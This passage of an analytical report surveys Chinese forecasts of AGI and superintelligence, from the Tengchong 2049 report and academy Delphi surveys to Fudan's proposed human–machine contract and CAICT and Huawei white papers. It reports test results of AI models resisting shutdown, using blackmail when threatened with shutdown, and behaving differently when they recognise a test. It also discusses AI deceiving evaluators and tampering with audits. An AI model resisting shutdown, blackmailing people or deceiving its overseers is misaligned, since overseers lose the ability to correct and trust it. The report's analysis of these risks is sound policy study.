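| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | September 2025 | AGI has human-level general cognitive abilities; superintelligence follows | None; AGI is "certain" | Chan |
| BAAI | Early 2026 or before | World models become the main path to AGI | 2026 | Qian |
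| Zhu Songchun, BIGAI | 2026 | An agent that grows step by step through a space of tasks | Already exists | Geopolitechs |

The two predictions whose dates have arrived are hard to score. Huang's year has passed, and people still disagree about whether machines can surpass the brain, partly because he didn't name a test. BAAI's prediction looks doubtful for China as a whole, since Qian found no agreed path among Chinese labs in 2026, and Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax were all investing heavily in coding agents.

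These dates shouldn't be averaged because they refer to different events, as the entries for Zhu and the DeepSeek researcher show. Zhu puts the first AGI agent in the present, but means a simulated child that learns in the right way. The researcher puts the takeover of human work, and with it the end of most people's jobs, ten to twenty years after 2025. Both could be right, even though their dates are at least a decade apart.

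Definitions that sound alike can also produce different dates. Suppose that in 2032 AI can do 85 of every 100 kinds of task that people do, and the other 15 are physical, such as bathing patients and fixing pipes. AI would then have passed the 80% mark that Wu set in February 2025. But if those 15 kinds of task take up 40% of all working hours, AI still wouldn't have taken over human work, and the DeepSeek researcher's prediction might not come true until 2040. Wu's September definition would give a third date, because it covers only cognitive abilities and bathing a patient may not count.

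## What do China's scientific academies forecast for AI by 2049?

*Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049*, a December 2025 report by a group of scientists and companies, predicts early AGI prototypes in 2030 and superintelligence in 2049. Chinese company leaders rarely name a year for either. Yang Yuliang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and former president of Fudan University, presented the report at the Tengchong Scientists Forum, an annual gathering in Yunnan province. The academies themselves use an older method, asking thousands of experts when each of several hundred technologies will arrive. These surveys have more influence on national plans than the Tengchong report does.

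### Who wrote the Tengchong report

The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) lists six compilers: the forum's centre, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and research arms of Huawei, Tencent, China Mobile and the State Power Investment Corporation. After a year of discussions, they produced ten "visions", which include superintelligence, household robots, flying cars and fusion power. They added ten "snapshots" of how these might change health care, schools, banking and other parts of life. The fullest English account is ruima's *What Chinese Scientists Think the World Could Look Like By 2049*, which is based on the 91-page English edition.

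Neither national academy is among the report's compilers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences did post a CGTN story about the forum on its members' website, *Global Scientists Gather in SW China's Tengchong to Drive Innovation* (2025). The Yunnan government and a national association of scientists hosted the forum, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *Tengchong Scientists Forum 2025 Opens in Yunnan* (2025). ruima therefore treats the report as the view of one organised group, not an official position.

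The report does not require any ministry to build anything, which foreign readers can easily miss. The columnist Steven Boykey Sidley, who relied on summaries, calls it a "construction schedule" in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* and writes that the Chinese state sets the destination and the market builds the road. His reading has some basis, since China Mobile and the power company are state-owned. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling was probably closer when he called it a "manifesto" in *State of the World 2026 with Bruce Sterling and Jon Lebkowsky* (Sterling and Lebkowsky 2026).

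Several of the report's visions also match the businesses of its compilers, which include China Mobile, a network operator, and Tencent, which sells games. The report envisions networks full of AI agents and expects AI to build big-budget games on its own by 2030. In a similar earlier partnership, researchers at an Academy of Sciences institute worked with Huawei staff on *面向2030年的人与科技发展愿景研究* (Leng, Li and colleagues, 2021), a study of life in 2030 that Huawei funded.

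### Why 2049?

The People's Republic turns 100 in 2049. The Communist Party plans to modernise the country in two steps, "basically" by 2035 and fully by the middle of the century. The preface to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *中国信息科学2035发展战略*, a book on information science, presents the academy's strategic studies as a contribution to that plan. It repeats Xi's demand that China be strong in education, science and talent by 2035.

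The Tengchong report's other date for AI, 2030, is the deadline the State Council set in 2017 for China to lead the world in the field. All three dates therefore come from the political calendar. Extrapolating from trends in computing power or test scores would be unlikely to produce the same three years. The centenary isn't a reason to expect superintelligence in 2049 instead of 2038 or 2070, though it may be useful for imagining China's future. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, told the Global Times that the time left until then was a perfect length for doing so.

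### From prototypes to superintelligence

The compilers grade AI and robots from L1 to L5, but give agent networks only dates. ruima lists these milestones:

| Year | AI | Robots | Agent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | L1–L2: agents for narrow fields | Research institutions are the main buyers | Not given |
| 2030 | L3: early AGI prototypes in core industrial work | Wider use begins | More than 200 billion agents |
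| 2035 | L4: partial self-evolution; jobs change significantly | About 30% of households begin to consider buying one | 6G networks |
| 2049 | L5: superintelligence | As common as smartphones | Trillions of agent nodes |

Some of these forecasts would be hard to check. For example, it is unclear what would count as a family "considering" a robot in 2035. The 2049 forecast is easier to check because it includes a price of several thousand yuan for advanced robots.

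Two hundred billion agents would be about two dozen for every person alive in 2030. But a travel company that started a new agent for each booking and deleted it an hour later could report millions of agents or almost none, depending on whether it counted every agent it had started or only those still running.

### Does self-improvement need a body?

The compilers consider "self-evolution", in which AI improves through its own experience, essential to AGI. According to ruima, they argue that it cannot emerge in a purely digital environment, because an agent needs a body that can feel force and temperature and has to learn by trial and error where outcomes are uncertain. A robot trained in a simulated kitchen, for example, can't learn how a wet plate slips unless programmers have included that in the simulation.

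Huawei's *智能世界 2035* also describes the physical world as the necessary route to AGI, but Huawei helped compile the Tengchong report, so this is hardly independent support.

If the theory is right, the AI forecast depends on the robot forecast, so a delay in robots should delay self-improving AI too. The compilers think that clumsy hands, a poor sense of touch and a shortage of training data are holding robots back. They expect a "data flywheel" to solve the data problem, with working robots collecting experience that improves all the robots, and more people buying robots as they get better. They expect the flywheel's effects to be visible by 2035, the year in which they also expect partial self-evolution.

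So far, software has advanced without robots. TC260 wrote in September 2026 that models already show a trend towards improving themselves, and the examples from Chinese laboratories involve code and simulated tasks. A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that software improves itself only where a computer can check the result, but that is a much weaker claim than saying self-evolution cannot happen digitally at all.

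### The 2049 milestone in mathematics

At L5, the compilers expect "paradigm-level" breakthroughs in knowledge that would take people decades. Mathematics offers an early test.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The question had been open since 1946. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours.

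It is hard to know how long mathematicians would have needed without AI. Erdős's problem might have taken them decades more. They may have been closer on Navier–Stokes, since Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, which also relied heavily on AI.

"Paradigm-level" is a higher standard than "hard", because a proof can settle an old question without giving mathematicians a new way to think about the subject. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that the real goal is understanding.

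Even so, AI has met part of the 2049 description 23 years early, though only in one field and without a body. This suggests that the forecast shouldn't rank all AI on a single scale, because AI can be near the top in mathematics while household robots are still near the bottom. Meeting part of the description early doesn't mean that superintelligence has arrived.

### Risk without worst cases

ruima was struck by how little hesitation the Tengchong report contains. The compilers name superintelligence, advanced gene editing and brain–computer interfaces without spending much time on whether anyone should pursue them, and they don't call for a pause. Their concerns are about privacy, dignity, inclusion and the purposes that technology should serve. They want "technology for good", but don't define "good" precisely enough for a regulator to apply it.

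These concerns would help people spot some real problems. In the snapshot of banking, financial tools can influence people's behaviour more precisely. Suppose that in 2049 a bank charges less interest to customers who walk 10,000 steps a day. Someone worried about inclusion would ask about customers in wheelchairs, and someone worried about privacy would ask who sees the step counts. But neither would necessarily ask whether the bank could still switch the system off. Debating what AI is for only makes sense if people will still be directing it, and after a loss of control they could not.

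The compilers must have known about this. Shanghai AI Laboratory had helped publish a framework with red lines for dangerous models five months earlier. Andrew Yao, who had recently called for a prohibition on superintelligence, spoke at the forum itself. *Scientists Discuss Future of Science and AI* (Sun and Zhao, 2025) reports that he acknowledged AI's potential for good but added a warning. The six organisations were writing a hopeful report together and may have left out what they couldn't agree on.

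The Chinese Academy of Engineering has been more direct about danger and more modest in its expectations of AI. *愿景驱动的中国工程科技2040发展战略研究* (2024), by an academy project team, presents nine visions of China in 2040, none of them about AGI or superintelligence. It predicts that decisions in manufacturing will shift gradually from people to machines, partly because the population will be very old. It also warns that many traditional occupations could disappear and that AI might manipulate or threaten people, though it mentions manipulation in only part of a sentence and doesn't explain how it might happen. Its general advice is to govern technology while developing it.

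### Asking thousands of experts

The engineers' visions draw partly on a Delphi survey, in which organisers question experts separately, show them the group's answers and question them again. This is meant to bring opinions closer together without letting the most senior person decide. The Academy of Engineering and the National Natural Science Foundation of China repeat their long-range study about every five years. Earlier rounds provided advice for the national science plans of 2016–2020 and 2021–2025.

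Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *中国工程科技2040技术预见方法体系及其应用*, describe the procedure for 2040:

1. Experts drew up a list of 897 technologies in 11 fields, with help from software that analysed papers and patents.
2. Other experts answered 12 questions about each technology they chose to assess. The questions covered its importance, the leading country, the main obstacles and the year it would arrive. Answers from people who knew the subject well counted for more.
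3. The organisers revised the list to 922 technologies and sent out a second questionnaire with the results of the first.
4. Panels used the answers to select 110 core technologies for particular fields, 25 that many fields could share and 21 that might be disruptive.

Suppose three experts estimate when a robot will be able to bathe a hospital patient safely. A specialist, whose answer counts three times, says 2030. A colleague, whose answer counts twice, says 2034, and an outsider, whose answer counts once, says 2046. The weighted average is 2034. After seeing this result, the outsider revises their estimate to 2040, and the average becomes 2033. The group now agrees more closely, even though no one has learned anything new about robots. The weights also favour specialists, who know most about the technology but may be too hopeful about their own work.

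In the second round, the organisers invited 9,839 people and 2,925 took part. They returned 26,907 questionnaires, about 29 for each technology. That is a reasonable panel for a specialised subject, though the people who replied may have been unusually enthusiastic.

Brain-inspired intelligence is one of the AI entries on the disruptive list. Zhou and colleagues expect it to lead to "super brain" chips and brain-like robots. Inclusion on the list means that a major breakthrough is possible by 2040, which is much less definite than Tengchong's "superintelligence in 2049".

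The Academy of Engineering also publishes shorter-term forecasts. China Daily's *Chinese Academy of Engineering unveils list of key emerging AI technologies* (2025) describes nearly 300 technologies that the academy expects to become "hotspots" within five to ten years. A technology can be a hotspot because many people are working on it, whether or not they succeed.

### Has anyone checked the forecasts?

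Zhou and colleagues admit that China has rarely evaluated its foresight. For the 2040 study, they asked experts to review the technologies the previous study had listed for 2035. The experts judged that about 17% no longer belonged on a list of future technologies and about 20% needed changes. These figures don't measure the forecasts' accuracy, because a technology might leave the list because engineers had built it or because people had lost interest in it.

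Expert opinion can also change quickly. In the survey for 2035, information specialists ranked "big data technology" 21st in importance in 2015 and first in 2016.

Hong Xuehai (2025), of the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, reviewed the academy's information technology roadmap to 2050 about 15 years after its publication and concluded that some of its important judgements had held up. But he was assessing his own academy's work in its own journal, and he didn't score the roadmap's overall accuracy. He thinks the basic inventions needed for true AGI are still 10 to 20 years away, or between about 2035 and 2045. The roadmap also makes it hard to accept CGTN's description of the Tengchong report as China's first comprehensive attempt at a long-term technology forecast.

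Japan has a better record of checking its forecasts. Zhou and colleagues report that between 62% and 73% of the technologies in Japan's first seven surveys eventually became real. This is encouraging for Delphi surveys in general, although some of those technologies may not have arrived in the predicted year. However, about 61% of the entries in information and related services changed between two recent Japanese surveys, held five years apart. A forecast made in 2025 for 2049 would have to hold up over almost five such intervals.

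The Chinese engineering academy could begin compiling a similar score in about a year, because its experts expected more than half of the technologies on the 2040 list to exist somewhere in the world before 2028.

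## How do Chinese university think tanks write about superintelligence?

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai, led by the philosopher Yang Qingfeng, asks how superintelligence would change human life, while the academies ask when particular technologies will arrive. The group proposes that people sign a contract with superintelligence, an idea it outlined in April 2025 and developed in a longer report in July 2026. The later report also differs from the official position on whether people must stay in control.

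### A minority report

In *ASI: Minority Report*, Yang, Liu and Yan (2025) argue that superintelligence is turning from science fiction into a practical problem. The title refers to how few people accept this. They begin their history of the idea with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" and an intelligence explosion in 1964. The dangers they list include AI that copies itself, AI that resists shutdown, and a self-aware AI that brings down civilisation.

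Even the people behind the report disagreed about superintelligence. Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025) describes the launch, where Yang called superintelligence "a tangible reality". Liu Yongmou of Renmin University, a co-publisher of the report, told the same audience that superintelligence research was a "dangerous fantasy". He dismissed AGI as a marketing ploy and said that using it to solve existing problems would be like putting out a fire with gunpowder. Yang later answered such sceptics in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (2026). He accepts that media stories about superintelligence can do harm, but thinks dwelling on them misdirects the discussion.

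### Three targets

*Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rejects three common assumptions: that AI progresses continuously from narrow systems to superintelligence, that it comes in levels, and that it is a tool.

Yang (2025) criticises the idea of continuous progress in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, comparing AI's development to a rock with cracks that have not yet broken open. In Yang's account, AI turns from a tool into an agent, then into a knower in its own right, and finally changes how people exist. If Yang is right, experience with chatbots may be a poor guide to superintelligence.

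Yang and colleagues think that grading AI by level works for ordinary systems but fails for AGI and superintelligence. They apply this objection to Google DeepMind's scale of AGI, the European Union's four classes of risk, and the yellow and red lines of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Their main evidence is that the EU did not finish its standards for high-risk systems on time, but this delay may only show that standards committees work slowly.

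Their alternative comes from the *Han Feizi*, a classic of Chinese political thought. A physician warns a duke that an illness is moving from his skin to his muscles and then to his stomach. When it reaches the marrow, the physician flees, because nothing can be done. Yang and colleagues recommend ethical guidelines for risks at the skin stage, compulsory measures for the muscles, stricter institutions for the stomach and law for the marrow, although the illness in the story is untreatable by then. These stages are still levels, but they add the useful idea that one leads to the next.

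### An "existential" risk that may not involve extinction

The Chinese edition divides AI's risks into two kinds. Empirical risks (经验性风险) come from narrow AI and AGI, and include misinformation, misuse and deception. Ontological risks (存在论风险) come from superintelligence and are changes in how people live and exist. The introduction to the English edition explains ontological risks but leaves out the explicit division.

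English-speaking readers could easily misunderstand the Fudan group's claim that superintelligence brings a risk "of an existential nature". In English-language writing about AI, "existential risk" usually means extinction or permanent ruin, but the Fudan group mostly means that AI would change what it is to be human. The group also classes deception as an empirical risk, which is awkward because an AI that deceives its evaluators may be escaping human control.

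The group calls the new danger "spherical risk", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who argues that people always live in shared spaces he calls spheres. A couple or a mother and child form a "bubble", a nation or religion forms a "globe", and modern society is a "foam" of people who are connected but isolated. Yang and colleagues think people and AI form new spheres, which gradually reshape people's thoughts and feelings. On this view, the risk has no clear boundary and nobody can calculate its probability.

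The group's main example is a 36-year-old American who became attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 and died by suicide two months later. His father sued Google. The group says the chatbot took the place of an intimate partner but could not bear a partner's responsibilities. This is a good description of a harm that tests for weapons knowledge would miss. But Gemini is not superintelligent, so the case does not show that superintelligence brings a new kind of risk. The group also claims that simple technical adjustments cannot reduce such risks, which goes too far. A chatbot that stopped romantic role-play and directed a distressed user to human help could protect some people.

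### A contract with a machine

Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contract. States form a "negative" contract out of fear or need, and leave it once they are strong enough. A "positive" contract is meant to create a good life that people and machines can share. The Fudan contract requires the machine to stop and ask when its rules conflict, unlike a blockchain "smart contract", a program that carries out an agreement automatically and cannot interpret it.

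One of the group's own examples is a rescuer who must break down a door although property law forbids it. Suppose a care robot in a Shanghai apartment block hears an old man fall behind his locked door. The process has five steps:

1. **Capture the situation.** The robot continuously monitors what it hears and does for signs of moral uncertainty.
2. **Measure the friction.** The robot compares its own predictions with those of a well-calibrated reference model. For each small piece of input, it subtracts the reference model's prediction error from its own, then adds up the differences. The group's sample code sets the limit at 0.5. If three pieces of input give differences of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15, the total is 0.60, and the robot stops for an audit. Public datasets with about 330,000 comparisons of human preferences give it a first guide to how people rank values.
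3. **Isolate the conflict.** A second system finds that the robot must break the door and must not break it. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot could justify any action at all. Four-valued logic allows a statement to be true, false, both or neither. The robot marks this one "both" and suspends it. It then tries to prove that the two rules serve the same higher purpose. If it can't, it refers the conflict to people.
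4. **Let people decide.** A small language model explains the conflict in plain language to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. Suppose they rule that rescue comes first when someone is probably injured.
5. **Update the contract.** The ruling becomes a new axiom, so the next robot can open the door at once.

Suspending the decision leaves the door shut and the old man on the floor while the committee meets, so in practice the property rule applies until someone overrules it. The delay matters less for decisions that can wait, such as whether a bank's AI may use medical records. For emergencies, the committee would need to rule on likely conflicts in advance.

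The friction score is a bigger problem because it measures surprise, which is a poor substitute for moral difficulty. An unfamiliar dialect could trigger an audit when nothing is ethically wrong, while a familiar injustice, such as refusing loans to people from poor districts, might produce no friction because both models predict it well. In the sample code, the total also grows with the length of the input, so a difference of 0.001 per piece would pass the limit after about 500 pieces, or roughly a page of text. A time window, which the group mentions elsewhere, would help with length, but the score would still measure surprise rather than moral difficulty.

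The targets are modest for a system that is supposed to handle superintelligence. The group wants it to detect more than 90% of conflicts and explain more than 95% of those clearly enough for the committee to rule. A system that just met both targets would miss 100 out of 1,000 conflicts and explain another 45 badly.

### Ethicist AI and scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Yang and colleagues call this an idealised path and propose an "Ethicist AI" that would supervise the contract and arbitrate when its terms are unclear.

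The Ethicist AI would first map how people in different cultures judge an action. Judgements of theft might form one cluster, while judgements of abortion might form two, in which case the contract should leave room for both views. When two legitimate values conflict, the system would look for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. For example, if one side wants doctors to treat the young first and the other insists that all lives are equal, doctors might give priority to the young in 80% of cases and to the old in 20%. The group doesn't specify what each side gains or loses, so these percentages are only illustrative. An equilibrium can also be very unfair, especially if one party is much stronger.

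Finally, the Ethicist AI would test the contract against extreme events, such as contact with aliens, and call a new negotiation if the terms failed. Calling a negotiation is its highest power, and it cannot rewrite the contract itself.

In the locked-door case, a Scientist AI could estimate how likely the man is to be badly hurt and how much each minute of delay might harm him. An Ethicist AI would identify the conflicting rules and call the committee. The two could work well together, since the committee would need those estimates. But Bengio wants to avoid the danger by building AI without goals, whereas the Fudan group assumes that a superintelligence with goals will exist and tries to bargain with it. The Fudan approach therefore depends much more on the machine keeping to the agreement.

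### What if the machine breaks the contract?

Yang and colleagues don't explain how to stop a superintelligence that breaks the contract. The audit can interrupt a task only if the AI measures its own friction honestly and obeys the interruption. A model that can disable a shutdown script, as in TC260's examples, could presumably tamper with an audit too.

The contract gives people grounds to blame the machine and the companies behind it, an idea the group takes from the moral philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Blame might work against a company, which has money and a reputation to lose, but it might not matter to a superintelligence.

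The group also proposes giving a superintelligence and an ordinary person equal votes on any revision to the contract. It reasons that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which a superintelligence would have no reason to obey because people could not enforce it. But a superintelligence could ignore a contract just as safely. It is also unclear who would get a vote, and if every agent in the Tengchong forecast had one, people would always be outvoted.

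Equal votes are hard to reconcile with the committee's final authority, and with official policy. The group writes in its conclusion that the future of human–machine relations is not about who controls whom. According to *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026), a notice from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), the report came out at the World AI Conference on 17 July, the same day Xi spoke there about keeping AI under human control. Chinese academics evidently have some room to depart from official policy, at least in abstract philosophical language.

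The group acknowledges that its remedy might fail. It imagines people caging a superintelligence and soon finding the cage open, or signing a contract and finding that every line can be reinterpreted. It argues that a contract is valuable because the parties can revise it, but this helps only if both still want to negotiate. The 2025 summary mentions "Gödel bombs", a phrase that suggests disabling a machine from within, but the 2026 report doesn't develop the idea. *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), CGAIG's announcement of Yang's book on the subject, includes a recommendation that warns that every strategy for responding to superintelligence "may prove ineffective".

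### Characters without dates

Yang and colleagues give no date or probability for superintelligence. They quote a prediction by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that AGI may arrive within five years, and write that humanity may have to choose between the cage and the contract in the "not-distant future". Their only timetable is for their own scheme, which would take six months to prepare, a year to test in selected regions and another 18 months to spread worldwide. They think nobody can calculate probabilities for superintelligence, but an official with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on this danger and how much on others.

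The most story-like passage describes three kinds of people. "Augmented Sapiens" think with the help of brain–computer interfaces. "Contractual Watchkeepers" hold encryption keys and inspect the logic of AI systems. The residents of "Ecological Reserves" refuse augmentation and live without algorithms. The English edition calls this division "a possible extension of sociological prediction", but the Chinese edition calls it an inevitable extension (必然延伸).

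A scenario like *AI 2027* needs both characters and dates. The passage has characters but no dates or events, and the Tengchong report has dates but no characters. Writing such a scenario would have exposed the gap in the Fudan contract. For example, if the reserve residents and their allies voted against a new power station in 2041 and a superintelligence built it anyway, the writer would have to decide who tries to stop it and whether they succeed.

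### How Fudan presented RAND

In March 2026, CGAIG published a Chinese adaptation of a report on AGI strategy by RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026) introduces the report as a way to move beyond the dispute between people who want rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat. It describes RAND's central concern as ensuring that humanity keeps its agency and options. The editors were most impressed by the claim that China and the United States both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed".

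This treats AGI as a danger to both countries rather than a prize for one of them. Yuan adds that RAND offers a prescription for "a shared future for humanity", a phrase that closely resembles a slogan of Chinese diplomacy. The editors say they kept to the logic of the original but made "refinements and stylistic adjustments", so the Chinese text is not an exact translation. They also state that the views belong only to the original authors, which lets a Chinese think tank circulate an American argument for cooperation without endorsing it.

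### Less philosophical approaches

At the same conference, the same centre released a more conventional report, *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026), which treats AI as a problem of security and relations between states. The report places existing AI at the third of OpenAI's five levels, the kind of scale that Yang's group rejects.

Chinese university think tanks worry mainly that nobody agrees on how to recognise AGI. Governments might miss its arrival and lose the chance to prepare, or tighten the rules too early and hold back useful technology. The think tanks also describe three "black swans", rare events with enormous consequences: AI becomes conscious, its abilities outgrow human control, or it pretends to follow the rules while pursuing something else. Their evidence for deception includes tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of scenarios when threatened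 with shutdown. These tests deliberately put the model under pressure, so the figure doesn't show how often it would do this in ordinary use.

Yao and colleagues want countries to agree on red lines for a few intolerable risks, including a systemic loss of control over highly autonomous systems and AI attacks on power grids or financial networks. They also want people to keep the final power to intervene in strategic decisions. For other risks, countries could regulate more flexibly and in different ways. This proposal is less original than a contract with a superintelligence, but diplomats could start work on it now. Both Fudan texts draw on RAND, an American think tank, but take quite different lessons from it. Yao and colleagues cite its warning that military AGI could produce "wonder weapons" and transform the balance of power.

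ShanghaiTech University's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026), a discussion note based on research by Google DeepMind, doubts that AGI will lead to superintelligence through a single, sudden intelligence explosion. It considers it more likely that there will be a series of AI-driven scientific advances, each with its own effects on society. Computing power and better algorithms could speed these up, while shortages of data and energy could slow them. A second ShanghaiTech note, *通用智能相变后的宏观格局与机遇* (2026), discusses economics and opportunities, and argues that the internet made information easy to get, ChatGPT did the same for knowledge, and AI able to act on its own has now brought civilisation to another turning point.

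So far, the first ShanghaiTech note fits the evidence better than Yang's picture of a rupture does. AI's uneven progress in mathematics and robotics looks more like many separate changes than one leap. If that continues, regulators will have chances to learn from failures in one field before AI becomes as capable in the next, and grading systems will be more useful than Yang and colleagues expect.

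## What kind of forecast is an industry white paper?

Unlike the Fudan philosophers, who write about superintelligence without giving dates, Chinese companies and industry institutes publish dozens of dates and percentages, mostly in white papers and blue books. Many of these organizations are also trying to bring about the future they describe. Huawei acknowledges this in its report on 2035, where it tells readers that opening the book means "defining the future" as well as looking ahead to it.

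### Who writes these reports, and what they gain

Two of the main publishers, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID, 赛迪), belong to the industry ministry. Their reports usually begin with government policy, then cover technology trends, company examples and recommendations. CAICT's January 2026 blue book on AI safety governance is typical. Its sister report on the AI industry, published the same month, follows a similar order, from technology to applications to governance.

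Industry white papers give ministries a digest of developments in business and abroad. For example, 赛迪研究院's *从麦肯锡《2025 年技术趋势展望》看我国未来产业前沿技术进展* (October 2025) turned a list of technology trends by McKinsey, an American consultancy, into advice on Chinese industrial policy.

The numbers in such digests are often second-hand. In its outlook for 2026, CCID quoted three market research firms, which expected China's AI market to grow by 30.6%, 41.8% or 47.1% a year, over periods of different lengths. If each rate held from 2025 to 2030, the market would grow to 3.8, 5.7 or 6.9 times its size. CCID doesn't choose between the forecasts. Together they support its point that analysts are optimistic, but a planner deciding how many data centres to approve would need to know which one was right.

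Companies that help with a white paper get publicity and a chance to influence standards. CAICT's blue book names no client, but it thanks 12 organisations for their guidance and support. It later uses five of them (Tencent, Alibaba, China Mobile, China Unicom and the Postal Savings Bank) as examples of good practice. CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, so companies that help with its research can make their views known before the standard is finished.

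The institute also benefits, because it supplies products for needs it has identified itself. In the chapter on problems, CAICT complains that industry has no agreed safety benchmark and no platform for sharing information about vulnerabilities. In the chapter on solutions, it presents its own benchmark, with more than a million test items, and its own vulnerability database, both of which may be useful.

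### From "AI Plus" to a checklist

The blue book opens with the State Council's "AI Plus" policy. CAICT then argues that unsolved problems such as invented answers, biased algorithms and emotional dependence on chatbots have become a serious obstacle to benefiting from the technology. This is a persuasive way to interest businesses in safety, but it gives most attention to the risks that slow adoption.

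CAICT proposes a framework called "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the development, deployment and use of AI. Suppose a coal mine's operator wants AI to schedule underground work. During development, managers would set limits on what the system may do, and engineers would test it with simulated attacks. During deployment, they would look for weaknesses such as a network port that anyone can reach without logging in. Once in use, the system would have to report its confidence in each decision and the main reasons for it, and the decision would be checked against a separate set of safety rules before anyone acted on it.

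A mine could follow this advice immediately, which is the genre's main strength. But CAICT gives few results. It reports that the Postal Savings Bank's filter greatly reduces the risk of improper answers, without giving the number of improper answers before or after the filter was introduced.

The blue book builds on four earlier CAICT reports, published between 2021 and 2024, about trustworthy AI, safety frameworks, governance and risk. It doesn't examine whether companies followed the advice in those reports or whether the advice worked.

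### Loss of control in a business report

CAICT discusses loss of control under the heading of technical flaws. It cites tests by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials even after testers told it to allow it. It also describes models that behave more safely when they recognise a test. It recommends misleading models about whether they are being tested, disguising dangerous tasks as routine ones, and monitoring models' written reasoning as well as their answers.

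These are serious methods, and CAICT credits them only to Western organisations. Its Chinese examples mostly involve filtering words, finding flaws in code and protecting data. Chinese companies seem to have the most work to report where they already face binding rules or ordinary commercial losses.

In its blue book, CAICT softens the October 2025 appeal for a prohibition on superintelligence. It reports only a warning from scientists that the technological turning point carries "huge potential risks", and does not mention the proposed prohibition.

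In its closing outlook, CAICT expects attention in the short and medium term to turn to fake content, explainable decisions, better management systems and safety tests for particular industries. For the distant future, it writes that AI may surpass human intelligence and even become self-aware, and that nobody can be sure its behaviour will match humanity's core interests. It gives no date for this and recommends research into safe design, flexible regulation and international cooperation.

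The short-term part of the forecast is already out of date. The Hugging Face break-in happened six months after publication, and agents that evade their operators became a central concern of TC260's next framework. CAICT had also described a worldwide shift from "macro" risks towards practical problems in industry. That was a fair summary of 2025, but by November 2026 the Party's theoretical journal was warning about human survival.

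### Huawei's numbers for 2035

Huawei's forecasts are much more precise. Huawei (2025) says it held more than 200 workshops and consulted over 100 experts for its report on the "intelligent world" of 2035. It predicts that more than 85% of companies will use AI, that AI will raise productivity by 60%, and that over 90% of Chinese homes will have intelligent robots. For 2030, Huawei expects manufacturers to have 1,000 robots for every 10,000 workers and renewable sources to generate 65% of the world's electricity.

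Huawei predicts that global computing capacity will reach 10²⁷ operations per second in 2035, or 100,000 times the 2025 level. Capacity would have to more than triple every year for a decade. Huawei gives no calculation alongside the figure. It also predicts that data centres will use 1.5 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2035. Even if that were ten times their 2025 consumption, they would have to do roughly 10,000 times as much computing per kilowatt-hour. Huawei proposes to achieve this with new hardware that uses light, quantum effects or circuits modelled on the brain, so the forecast depends on several inventions succeeding.

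One prediction does come with some reasoning. Huawei writes that the length of task AI can complete alone doubles every seven months and will reach eight years by 2035. Its example of such a long task is discovering general relativity. Ten years contain about 17 doublings, which would turn a half-hour task into one of seven and a half years, so the arithmetic roughly works if AI started at half an hour in 2025. The prediction's weakness is that it assumes a steady pace. AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that progress in mathematics, at least, may be well ahead of that pace.

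Other numbers conflict. Huawei expects household robots to enter large-scale production only around 2035, at a little under $10,000 each, yet it also expects nine in ten Chinese homes to own a robot that year. The Tengchong report, which Huawei's research arm helped compile, predicts that only about 30% of households will begin considering one by then. Huawei describes robots that do housework and provide companionship, so simple devices such as robot vacuum cleaners probably don't explain its higher figure.

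Some uncertainty also disappears in the English summary. In Chinese, Huawei calls it a "key assumption" (关键的假设) that nine billion people will have 900 billion AI agents, but in English it says they will. The English summary also broadens a forecast about energy. In Chinese, Huawei predicts that new energy sources will supply over half of electricity, but in English it predicts that wind and solar will supply half of the "global energy mix", which would also include fuel for cars, ships and heating.

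Huawei's assumption about agents is far above other estimates. IDC, a market research firm whose chief China analyst advised Huawei on the report, expects 2.2 billion active agents in 2030, growing by 139% a year. At that rate, there would be about 173 billion in 2035, less than a fifth of Huawei's total. Huawei may be counting all existing agents, while IDC counts only active ones.

### Scoring an earlier forecast

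In 2018, Huawei published *GIV 2025*, a similar set of predictions for 2025, and explained how it made them. Analysts collected past figures and fitted several curves to them. Specialists then chose the curve that best matched their view of the business. *GIV 2025* admits that subjective judgement can't be removed entirely from forecasting.

To forecast the world's annual output of data, the analysts fitted a curve with five adjustable coefficients to less than a decade of figures. It matched the past almost perfectly, but a curve that flexible often does, whether or not it predicts well. If 2009 counts as year one, the formula gives about 173 zettabytes for 2025. Huawei published 180 and didn't explain the difference. The curve for internet use was a safer choice because it was simpler and had a natural ceiling at 100%.

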